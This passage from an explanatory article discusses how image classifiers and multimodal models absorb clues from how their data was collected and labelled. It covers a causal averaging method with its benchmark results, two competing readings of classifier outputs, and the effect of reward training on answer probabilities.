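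P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(r | x) Σ P(y | r, x′) P(x′),

where the first sum runs over embeddings r and the second over pictures x′ from the training set. In practice the network receives the embedding of one picture and small patches of another. During training, both pictures belong to the same class, so the patches supply the low-level clues. To classify a new picture, the method averages the outputs over 256 random choices of x′, so the patches should no longer favour the label that the new picture's own background suggests.

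The same kind of averaging would help with the vessels. The probability of a cup is 2/3 for studio pictures and 1/9 for the others, and each camera took half of the whole dataset, so the average is 0.39. This differs slightly from the shop's true figure of 1/3 because the formula assumes that low-level patterns influence the causal factors, whereas in the example the class influenced the choice of camera. But 0.39 applies to both cameras, so the classifier would answer "mug" every time, which is right for 200 of the 300 pictures.

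| Test under changed conditions | Ordinary training | Same network, no averaging | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet sketches, SimCLR encoder | 27.4% | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet sketches, ResNet-50 encoder | 14.5% | 19.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the gain on digits and birds appeared before any averaging, so the causal formula explains only part of it. The gains on sketches are smaller, and the team reported the best score on the test pictures because it had no separate set for choosing between versions of a model. Accuracy usually falls when a model stops using a clue that works, and on digits with the familiar backgrounds it fell from 99.5% to 82.9%.

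The guarantee also assumes that the labelling process stays the same. That assumption is plausible when birds appear against new backgrounds, but it fails when two hospitals use different software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, or when labels come from captions instead of annotators.

### Can both readings be right?

A classifier's output can be read as a conditional probability, which is what training rewards, or as object recognition, which is an ability a trained model may or may not have. A classifier that gives the label "mug" a probability of 0.999 when the picture clearly shows a mug fits both readings. They conflict only if object recognition means that the output reports the object regardless of how the picture was produced. In that case, the output should depend on the pixels only through what they reveal about the object.

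That claim and the conditional-probability reading imply different results from retraining. Suppose researchers retrain a classifier on the same scenes but make one camera four times as common among cups as among mugs. If the network estimates p(y | x) well, its odds of "cup" should rise by a factor of four for every picture from that camera, however clear the object is. The probability would change noticeably only for ambiguous vessels, so measuring accuracy alone could miss the effect. If the network recognises objects, the odds should not change. A partial shift would show how far the network falls between the two.

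The two readings also differ on what should happen as networks fit their data better. Under the conditional-probability reading, networks should make fuller use of any trace of collection or labelling that still adds information, while under the object-recognition reading they should use such traces less. The results so far are mixed. Northcutt and colleagues' larger networks seemed to repeat more of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, but Xiao and colleagues' more accurate networks were less affected by misleading backgrounds. Better use of every clue would explain both findings, because a network that extracts more information from the object needs the background less.

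### Models that answer questions about pictures

A multimodal language model writes its answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Its initial training minimises cross-entropy on the next piece of text, so the derivation applies again, with the picture, the question and the answer so far in place of x. The model estimates how people's text continues in such a context, so the habits of the people who wrote the text affect what it learns. If people who write questions for training mostly ask about things that are in the picture, "yes" becomes a likely answer to "Is there a clock?" even before the model uses any information from the picture.

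Developers usually train these models further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Suppose graders would accept "mug" for 70 of 100 identical pictures and "cup" for the other 30. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is rewarded on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pictures, while one that always answers "mug" is rewarded on 70%. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single answer, and the probability it gives that answer is no longer an estimate of how often people would say "mug". The favoured answer still depends on the graders' labels, so a systematic error in them would pass into the model just as ImageNet's errors do.

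Multimodal models repeat ImageNet's labelling mistakes less often than classifiers trained on its labels, as the scores on relabelled pictures showed. Either reading would predict this, since multimodal models learned from other data. To find out whether they learned associations from how their own data was collected and labelled, researchers would have to ask them the same question about one scene photographed in different ways, then compare the answers with the associations in the training data, which is mostly private for the strongest models.
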